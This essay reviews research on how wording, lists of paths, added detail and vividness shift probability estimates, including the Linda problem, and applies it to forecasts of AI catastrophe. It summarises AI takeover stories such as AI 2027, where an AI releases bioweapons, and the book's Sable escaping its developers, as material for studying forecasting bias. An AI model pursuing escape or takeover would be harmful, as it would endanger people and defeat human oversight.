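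Diverse examples might instead raise estimates by reminding people of more parts of the category. In a test of this, another 494 people each judged one event, either owning a car or having had an illness, and then had 45 seconds to name other examples. Estimates were again higher for the diverse lists, 66% against 61%. People who read those lists named examples from slightly more subcategories (2.99 against 2.76), but did not name significantly more examples or find the task easier. None of these measures accounted for the higher estimates. The cause remains unknown, but it may be that a diverse list looks more representative of the whole category.

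In the last experiment, misreading was unlikely. The researchers told 297 people that someone had bought every ticket numbered above 50 in a 100-ticket lottery, so the chance of winning was exactly 50%. One group rated the probability that this person would win with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any other of their tickets. The other group rated the same probability, but with tickets 57, 74 and 89 named instead. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.68 for the similar numbers and 3.98 for the spread-out ones.

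### Totals below 100%

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to less than 100%, even when there were only two outcomes. The Tel Aviv physicians' totals, by contrast, exceeded 100%. Macchi and colleagues argue that people often judge probability by the evidence for the outcome named in the question. If little evidence comes to mind for either outcome, both can get low probabilities. Someone who has heard of neither player in a chess final that can't end in a draw might give each a 40% chance of winning, although one of them must win.

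A forecaster who sees little evidence about the long-term effects of AI might give catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance and no catastrophe a 70% chance. An interviewer who asked only about the chance of catastrophe would record a 10% risk, while one who asked only about the chance of no catastrophe and subtracted the answer from 100% would record 30%.

### What this implies for questions about AI

These experiments suggest several predictions about AI forecasts, all untested extrapolations. A question that lists exotic routes to an AI takeover, such as self-copying nanomachines or hypnotic images, "or some other route", could get a lower answer than a question about AI takeover in general, because the exotic routes would draw attention away from more plausible ones, such as cyberattacks. In the experiment with pets, estimates fell from 56.2% to 44.6%, a 37% reduction in the odds. If the odds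 of an AI catastrophe fell by the same proportion, an estimate of 5% would become 3.2%.

A varied list of plausible routes could instead raise the estimate. A list containing an engineered virus, an attack on power grids and a gradual takeover of government should produce a higher estimate than a list of three kinds of engineered virus. In the pilot study of diversity, the change from 49% to 55% raised the odds by roughly a quarter. The same increase in odds would turn 5% into about 6.2%. It is less certain that a varied list would produce a higher estimate than a packed question. The average for the pilot's packed version fell between those of the two lists, but only 30 people answered it.

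Exotic lists are often also varied, and then the two effects would push the estimate in opposite directions. Readers also differ in what they find exotic. A gradual takeover of government is a familiar idea to AI safety researchers, but someone who knows AI catastrophe from films about killer robots may find it strange and unconvincing. The same list could therefore raise one group's estimates and lower the other's.

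These predictions concern a single question that contains a list, so they do not conflict with the high totals from doctors and search planners, who judged each possibility separately. A forecaster judging each path alone will usually give even an exotic one a probability above zero, and adding that number increases the total.

The wording of the residual matters too. An incomplete list of AI risks with no residual describes a narrower event and should get a lower probability. Complete lists have sometimes raised estimates. For example, people thought "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than a trial not ending in a guilty verdict. But Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted such a rise in three problems and found it in two, according to the 2001 paper. *Memory and Probability* attributes people's neglect of residuals to memory, since "other causes of death" covers events so unlike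 one another that few come to mind.

| Condition | Expected effect on the estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | None, or a rise | Sloman and colleagues found no effect; Dasgupta and colleagues found a rise |
| Atypical, weak examples | Fall | Experiments on diseases, pets and photographs |
| Atypical, strong examples | Rise | Predicted by the narrow interpretation conjecture; weak support from time estimates |
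| Diverse instead of similar examples | Rise | Four experiments by Hadjichristidis and colleagues |
| Familiar details that make the description harder to process | Fall | Six studies by Redden and Frederick |
| A low probability attached to each path | Fall, smaller if readers add the figures up | Ingendahl and colleagues |
| Residual stated | Either direction, depending on the examples | The experiments on typicality and diversity |
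| No residual, incomplete list | Fall, which is correct because the event is narrower | Rules of probability |
| No residual, complete list | None, or a rise | Rottenstreich and Tversky's problems |

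## How added detail makes a scenario seem more likely

Unlike a list of several paths to an event, a story follows one path in detail. Psychologists have found that people often think a story is more likely when it contains more detail, although adding detail can never make it more likely.

### Why details lower a scenario's probability

By the chain rule, adding a detail to a story multiplies the story's probability by the detail's probability given the rest of the story, which is at most 1. A detail that is certain leaves the probability unchanged, while one that is 90% likely reduces it by a tenth. Ten such details leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original probability, and twenty leave 12%.

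The rule also applies to details that explain the rest of the story. Suppose a story says that an AI system escapes from its developers' control, and the author adds that a careless engineer gave it the passwords. The detail makes the escape easier to understand, but the longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one, which already covered escapes caused by careless engineers along with every other kind. By contrast, news that an engineer had actually given a system the passwords would be evidence that an escape was more likely.

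Three psychological effects could make stories persuasive. People may judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, which breaks the rules of probability. Imagining or explaining an outcome may make it seem more likely. Vivid language may convince people more than plain language with the same content.

### Linda and the details that fit her

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

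They explain it by representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When they left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly.

*Typicality and reasoning fallacies* (Shafir, Smith and Osherson, 1990) tested this explanation with 14 personality descriptions and 28 conjunctions. One group of students rated how typical each person was of a category, and another rated the probability that the person belonged to it. The more a detail increased typicality, the more it increased judged probability (correlation 0.83). For instance, students gave Linda a 24% chance of being a bank teller and a 40% chance of being a feminist bank teller. The effect was much smaller when the two parts went well together, as in "feminist teacher". Some details correctly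 lowered the estimate. Students gave Ralph, a former student council president who had graduated at the top of his class, a 71% chance of being a lawyer but only 51% of being a lawyer and the president of a labour union.

Details can also make a story more convincing by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had included a randomly chosen man, Mr F. Of these students, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G, so his age could not help explain Mr F's heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

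### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both "a Russian invasion of Poland" and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters gave the narrower event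 more than three times the probability of the broader one.

Two other questions produced smaller differences:

| Respondents | Shorter description | Longer description | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.14% / 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% / 0.36% |
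| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% / 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and that the first probability, which is much higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. The health survey gives some support for this. Students who committed the fallacy in one version estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had one, and their average was 59%. The first group's average was lower, so they had not simply answered the second group's question, but they may have started from its answer and adjusted too little.

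Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one description, so nobody gave contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman call such a difference between groups a conjunction error and reserve "fallacy" for mistakes in direct comparisons. People who read a story about the future are usually in the same position as the forecasters, because they don't see a shorter version to compare it with.

The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce errors, so their results don't show how common these errors are. Random variation in people's judgments can also produce some of these errors. A test of the conjunction rule would also miss cases where someone greatly overestimates a story's probability but doesn't rank the story as more likely than any of its parts.

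### Disputes over wording and frequencies

Critics have argued that many people who seem to commit the conjunction fallacy understood the question differently than intended. Someone who sees both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell, but 57% of the students still rated the longer statement more probable.

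They found the same error among doctors and could check this explanation with them. In a set of medical problems, an average of 91% of answers rated a pair of symptoms more probable than the less typical symptom alone. Of 62 doctors asked how they had understood a single listed symptom, 60 said that the patient could have others as well. People might also take "probable" to mean something else, such as "plausible". To avoid the word, the researchers had students bet on sequences of rolls of a coloured die. With real money at stake, 65% chose a sequence that contained the whole of a shorter option and so could not be the better bet.

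Asking for numbers of people instead of probabilities sometimes reduces the error. In the health survey, 65% of students committed the fallacy when they estimated what percentage of men fitted each description. Among students asked how many men in a sample of 100 fitted each description, the rate was 25%. It fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about whether such formats eliminate the effect. In 2001 they ran three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or how many were "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that some people took the second phrase to mean everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, which is a larger group. He expected the effect to disappear with the clearer wording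 "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. The results were mixed.

*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people. It also included the original study's second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. Each participant judged only one category for each character.

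| Category | Linda: average number in 100 | James: average number in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting trait (feminists / artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely trait (bank tellers / Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the estimate for feminist bank tellers was about twice the estimate for bank tellers, and the clearer wording made no detectable difference. There was no conjunction effect for James. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on context. The results may differ because "artist" fitted James less well than "feminist" fitted Linda.

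In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that people offered small payments committed the conjunction fallacy less often than Tversky and Kahneman had reported. The rate fell sharply when people could consult others, especially in groups of three. The economists therefore doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions.

These remedies may work mainly by helping people notice that one statement includes the other. That would explain why Chandrashekar and colleagues, whose participants had no second statement to compare, still found the effect with a frequency question. Statistical training also seems to help only when people can compare the statements. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy when they rated the two statements about Linda side by side, compared with 82%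 of undergraduates. But when each person judged only one of the statements, training made no difference. A team that discusses a single AI takeover story may therefore get less protection from the fallacy than the groups who discussed Linda.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

A story can also raise the probability people give to the general outcome it ends in. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because they judge only one event. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who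 imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win–loss record did not differ. Explaining the imagined event had no additional effect.

The students learned nothing about the election from the exercise, except perhaps reasons they thought of themselves. Such reasons can be good, but since Carroll chose which outcome each student imagined, the students should have allowed for having thought about only one side.

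Psychologists have found similar results when they ask people for explanations. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but afterwards thought it more likely. In a later study, people who had explained why a social theory might be true remained more confident in it a week later.

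One explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which can produce conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place and gave a median of 4.7, although this category includes every word in the first. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar effect in mock jurors, who gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

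Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, proposes instead that people who imagine or explain an event temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they look for evidence that fits the assumption, interpret unclear evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. If Koehler is right, people can become more confident without vivid images. An analyst who spends a week working out in dry technical terms how an AI takeover could succeed might raise her estimate as much as a novelist who imagines one vividly.

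### Vividness

Researchers usually call information vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. A vivid account of an AI attack might describe a nurse in a crowded hospital, while a plain one would give the number of patients. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all", although many people assume that vivid accounts are more convincing. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, also found that vividness often makes no difference, and that it can make people's judgments either more or less favourable.

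Later evidence is more positive. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. Vivid messages changed people's attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and their intentions to act by 0.39. These are small to medium effects. However, the experiments measured outcomes such as whether people liked a product or planned to follow health advice, not how probable they thought an event was. Some also compared personal testimonials with neutral information, so the vivid messages may have differed in content as well as style.

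There is therefore little direct evidence that more colourful writing raises probability estimates. If a takeover story raises them, the causal steps it describes and the time readers spend imagining the outcome are better-supported explanations. Vivid writing could still contribute by making the outcome easier to imagine.

### Scenario exercises with political experts

Organisations often use scenarios to help planners consider more than one future. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes testing this practice on political experts. The experts judged the probabilities of several possible futures for a country, such as Canada with or without Quebec's secession, and worked through more detailed scenarios for each. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures then added up to well over 100%.

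The most susceptible experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises were those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Foxes had a better forecasting record than hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory. Tetlock had expected open-minded thinking to protect people from bias, and it generally helped in his other studies. He thinks foxes raised more of their probabilities here because they found more of the scenarios believable, while hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory.

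New information cannot justify such totals. An expert who discovers a new route to Quebec's secession has reason to think secession more likely, but she must lower the probability of Canada staying together. If the probabilities of all the futures rise, at least some of the increase is distortion.

### Adding a second scenario

Considering another outcome can also reduce the effect of a story. In many experiments, people who had explained one outcome gave less one-sided estimates after also explaining its opposite. They may split the difference between the two outcomes, or become so unsure that they choose the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman suspected instead that explaining a second outcome makes people realise that the event is hard to predict, so they go on to consider further outcomes.

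They tested these possibilities in three experiments, using events with more than two possible outcomes. For example, a pupil who moves from special education to an ordinary class might do better, worse or the same. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, and participants went on to consider outcomes they had not been asked to explain. This worked only if they found the second outcome plausible. For a reader of an AI takeover story, an equally detailed story in which operators notice the dangerous system and shut it down might therefore reduce the bias, but only if she finds the shutdown plausible.

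More scenarios helped here but led to excessive totals in Tetlock's study, possibly because people gave their answers differently. On a single scale between two outcomes, moving towards one means moving away from the other. Tetlock's experts gave each future a separate probability, so a good scenario for one future did not force them to lower the rest.

### Telling information from distortion

A higher estimate after a story is not always a mistake. A forecaster who had overlooked Poland in 1982 could learn from the longer question that an invasion might lead the United States to break off relations. In that case, the answers to the shorter question may have been too low, rather than the answers to the longer one too high. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is little evidence of which estimate was better when both were below 1%.

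Some of Tversky and Kahneman's results fit this interpretation. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the oil question had a smaller effect because people who think of a large fall in consumption already think of higher prices. They also described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings. One group's list said that he had killed an employee, and the other's added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise estimates when it is plausible and does not come to mind immediately, which is also when it gives people the most new information.

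However, missing information cannot explain the direct comparisons. The students who judged Linda saw both statements together, so the longer one could not have reminded them of anything they had overlooked when judging the shorter one.

The size of an increase can also help to separate the two. If a story brings up a new path to catastrophe, the estimate should rise by the probability that this path leads to catastrophe in futures where the paths already counted would not. Suppose a forecaster starts at 3% and reads a story in which an AI system designs a crop disease. She had never considered this path and gives it a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a quarter of that 1% overlaps with paths she had already counted, her new estimate should be 3.75%. An answer of 8% would need another justification, such as an argument in the story that made her trust AI developers less. The 1% covers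 AI-designed crop diseases in general, and the story itself, with its particular company, crop and date, is much less likely.

To measure distortion, researchers would need to keep the information the same while they changed the form of the story. They would also have to ask everyone about the same general event, with the same deadline and answer scale, unlike in the Polish experiment. Several comparisons would be useful:

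| Groups to compare | What stays the same | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary of a path, or no text | The question | New information, or more attention to a known path |
| The same comparison, among people who had already listed the path | The question and knowledge of the path | More attention, if the summary adds no new argument |
| Detailed story, or plain summary of the same path | The causal steps and arguments | An effect of narrative detail |
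| Vivid or plain version of one story | The plot, arguments and length | An effect of vividness |
| Story of a catastrophe, or an equally detailed story of how people prevent one | Length, style and reading time | An effect of the outcome described, including any new arguments |

Simply comparing people's estimates before and after they read a long story, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, does not separate these influences. Readers may also take the choice of story as a hint. A researcher could weaken that effect by letting them see a coin toss or die roll decide which of several stories they read.

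## AI takeover stories and the estimates of people who read them

Two stories of an AI takeover have become especially prominent. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters released in April 2025. The other is in the middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critics suspect that such stories persuade readers by their detail. Several research teams have measured how messages about AI risk change people's views, but few asked people to estimate probabilities.

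### What a reader has to accept

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In late 2025 the company trains Agent-1, an AI that is very good at helping with AI research. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and never stops learning, and Agent-3 follows about three months later. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing AI research at about 50 times human speed. By then, China has stolen one of the company's systems.

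The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States slows down to make its AI's reasoning understandable to humans, and the future goes well. In the other, the race with China continues, and in mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the few survivors.

The book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developers and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one possible route to extinction. They argue that anyone can predict that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity without being able to predict how, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. Someone who finds Sable's escape implausible can therefore still accept the book's conclusion.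 In *AI 2027*, later events depend more heavily on earlier ones, since each agent helps to build the next.

### Marcus's objection and the authors' reasons

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that *AI 2027* relies on storytelling where it should be forecasting. It reminds him of the Linda problem, because he thinks people love vivid scenarios but are not very good at judging how likely they are. He points to thriller-like passages about the president's private worries, and complains that *AI 2027* does not estimate how likely other scenarios are.

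To illustrate how improbable the story is, Marcus supposes that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The probability that all eight occur is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He considers 5% generous, but independence is a simplification, because an Agent-2 would make an Agent-3 more likely.

The calculation also applies only to this story on this timetable. If a different AI killed everyone in 2040, the story would be wrong, but an AI catastrophe would still have happened. Marcus accepts that some steps might happen later than they do in the story. His comparison with Linda is a claim about how readers think, but he gives no data on readers.

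The authors also expect events to depart from their story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that it was "just one of many possible futures". It seemed the most likely one to the authors, but he thought the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. His co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a future in detail and offering specific hypotheses is useful. The team therefore tried to write the most plausible story it could at that level of detail.

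AI 2027 also expresses less confidence in the later parts of its story. Its authors run a role-playing exercise based on the scenario, and AI 2027 explains that the exercise starts in April 2027 because this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Each run of the exercise turns out differently.

None of these statements gives a probability for the whole story, and the most likely story can still be very unlikely. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 tosses is 20 heads, which has a probability of only 0.004%, but the chance of getting more heads than tails is about 76%. Similarly, someone could think without contradiction that *AI 2027* is the most likely detailed story, that it almost certainly won't happen as written, and that an AI catastrophe is quite probable.

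The authors can also point to an earlier success, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, calls it remarkably accurate, though some events, such as American limits on chip exports to China, came years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected. This is evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts well, but one success is weak evidence of how often detailed scenarios come true, especially as people are more likely to remember the ones that did.

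### Studies that asked for a probability

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read a news article or watched a video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

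The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the articles and videos. People asked the same question twice may guess that the researcher expects a change. The videos and articles also differed in content and speakers, so the advantage of video may have had nothing to do with how easily viewers could picture the outcome.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which people estimated the probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. One was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points after the other ten. Overall, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer.

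The control argument raised estimates less often than most of the others, but two arguments about real risks raised them even less often. The least effective argument cited expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%. Participants initially estimated 24% on average, so some may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. A takeover story might likewise affect estimates differently when objections appear beside it.

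*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the only one of these studies directly connected with either text. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard summarising the book's case. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming outsiders largely left AI companies alone.

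Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 54 of them did not change their answers. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
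| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Learning new arguments could explain why newcomers' estimates changed more. But newcomers may also have imagined an AI catastrophe for the first time, which could have distorted their estimates and produced the same pattern. The fall in experts' estimates came from only two people.

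The study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, although the survey was anonymous. Since he presented the general case for extinction, the results provide little evidence about the effect of the book's takeover story.

### Experiments that compared different texts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, each randomly assigned one of four readings. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents a vivid scenario of the near future. The others were an argument about AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

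Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but did not estimate a probability. Concern rose slightly, but Severin Field found no statistically significant differences between the readings. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also made different arguments, so even a clear difference in their effects would not have shown that vividness was responsible.

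*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments on news headlines, with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Some saw five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. For capability, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, so their answers mix what AI could do with what it will do. In the later experiments, participants also rated the likelihood of various outcomes within ten years. The main article gives no effect size for the likelihood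 of existential risk, only inconsistent results for the likelihood of immediate harms.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited articles about language models and recommendation systems to make the technology sound more or less human without changing the content. For example, one version said that nobody understood how the models "think", and the other said that nobody understood the mechanisms behind them. The researchers measured 13 opinions before and after reading, including whether people might lose control of AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13.

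After reading unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, a separate group of 97 people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style. But calling an AI a thinker is a much smaller change than turning an argument into a story with characters, dates and a plot.

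### Vivid and personal stories

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the experiment closest to a test of vividness. Tabi Ward and her colleagues wrote two short versions of each story about dangers such as deepfakes and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version described an individual victim, while the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Each of the 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia read one story.

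All the stories increased concern about AI risks, and those about individual victims increased it more than the others did. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, because participants rated the victim stories as more vivid, but a figure caption in the same article reverses these ratings. The versions also differed in content, since only one gave figures for the number of people affected. People can also become more worried about a danger without thinking it more likely, for instance by realising how much a victim would suffer.

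In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further by making participants the main characters. Their AI system helped people write stories about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment had 1,007 participants and used a story about a long wait for a doctor after cuts to American science funding. The other had 894 participants and used a story about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read a professionally written story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated.

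| Effect of writing a personal story (standard deviations) | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

"Closeness" combined answers to questions such as how clearly people could imagine the effects on themselves. The main outcomes did not include how likely people thought the events were, so the experiments cannot show whether imagining the events made them seem more likely.

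Campaigners' message tests measure how compelling people find a message, rather than how likely they think an event is. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,063 Americans several sets of four short messages about AI and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. That result doesn't show that people think extinction is unlikely, since they may find a message about their children's safety more compelling for other reasons.

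None of these studies tests how the amount of narrative detail in an AI takeover story affects readers' probability estimates when the argument stays the same.

| Study | What differed between the texts | Did people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Article or video, and its content | Yes |
| AI Impacts | The argument | Yes |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing; everyone attended the same event | Yes, by choosing a range |
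| Field | Author, argument and style | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Topic of the headlines | No, but they rated its likelihood on a scale |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or neutral wording; separate articles on AI's dangers | No |
| Ward | Individual victim or statistics | No |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Personal story, someone else's story or unrelated writing | No; the stories were not about AI risk |
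| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and wording of short messages | No |

The belief that takeover stories inflate probability estimates therefore rests mainly on experiments about other subjects, such as Linda and the invasion of Poland. The studies that collected probability estimates found average increases of about 1 to 7 percentage points, which could reflect new information, distortion or both.

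### Details that readers reject

Details can also make a story less convincing. The scenario in the science-funding experiment included a 14-month wait for a specialist, which was the second most common theme both in what participants said had worked and in what they said hadn't. The wait helped some participants imagine the consequences, but others thought it was unrealistically long. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

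Some of Field's experts reacted to their readings in the same way. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". If detail persuades some readers and puts others off, the average estimate could hide both effects.

Specific claims also give critics something to test. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenges the scenario's sudden biological attack. The story describes a world that has cured ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that such a world would also have much better air filtration, virus detection and vaccines. An attack might then kill many people but would probably not wipe out humanity as cleanly as the story describes. Buterin still favours slowing the development of superintelligent AI, and warns against treating either the scenario's details or his own arguments as near-certain.

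A reader who accepts Buterin's objection should lower her estimate only to the extent that it depended on that kind of attack. For example, she might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, with one percentage point for a sudden biological attack and four for all other paths. If he convinces her that the attack is only half as likely to succeed, her estimate should fall to 4.5%, or further if the same defences would block other paths. If she dismissed the whole risk because one ending was implausible, she would be treating the story as the only way a catastrophe could happen.

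## What can go wrong when stage probabilities are multiplied

Critics suspect that splitting a forecast into stages makes the estimate too low, even though giving every step a probability might seem to protect a forecaster from being carried away by a story and estimating too high. Their best-known example comes from American politics.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

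One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 2% probability should happen one time in fifty. But Silver himself came to think his estimate was too low. By early January he was giving Trump 12% or 13%, according to Fortune (2016). In a later article, quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate from the start. He also admitted that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

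*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) points out that every candidate faced similar stages, such as surviving scrutiny, doing well in the early states and collecting delegates. If each of the 17 candidates had a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, their chances of winning would add up to only about 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. The calculation is wrong because it ignores that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. A candidate who wins early states gains momentum, and whatever helped him win them will probably help him again.

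### Yudkowsky's three errors

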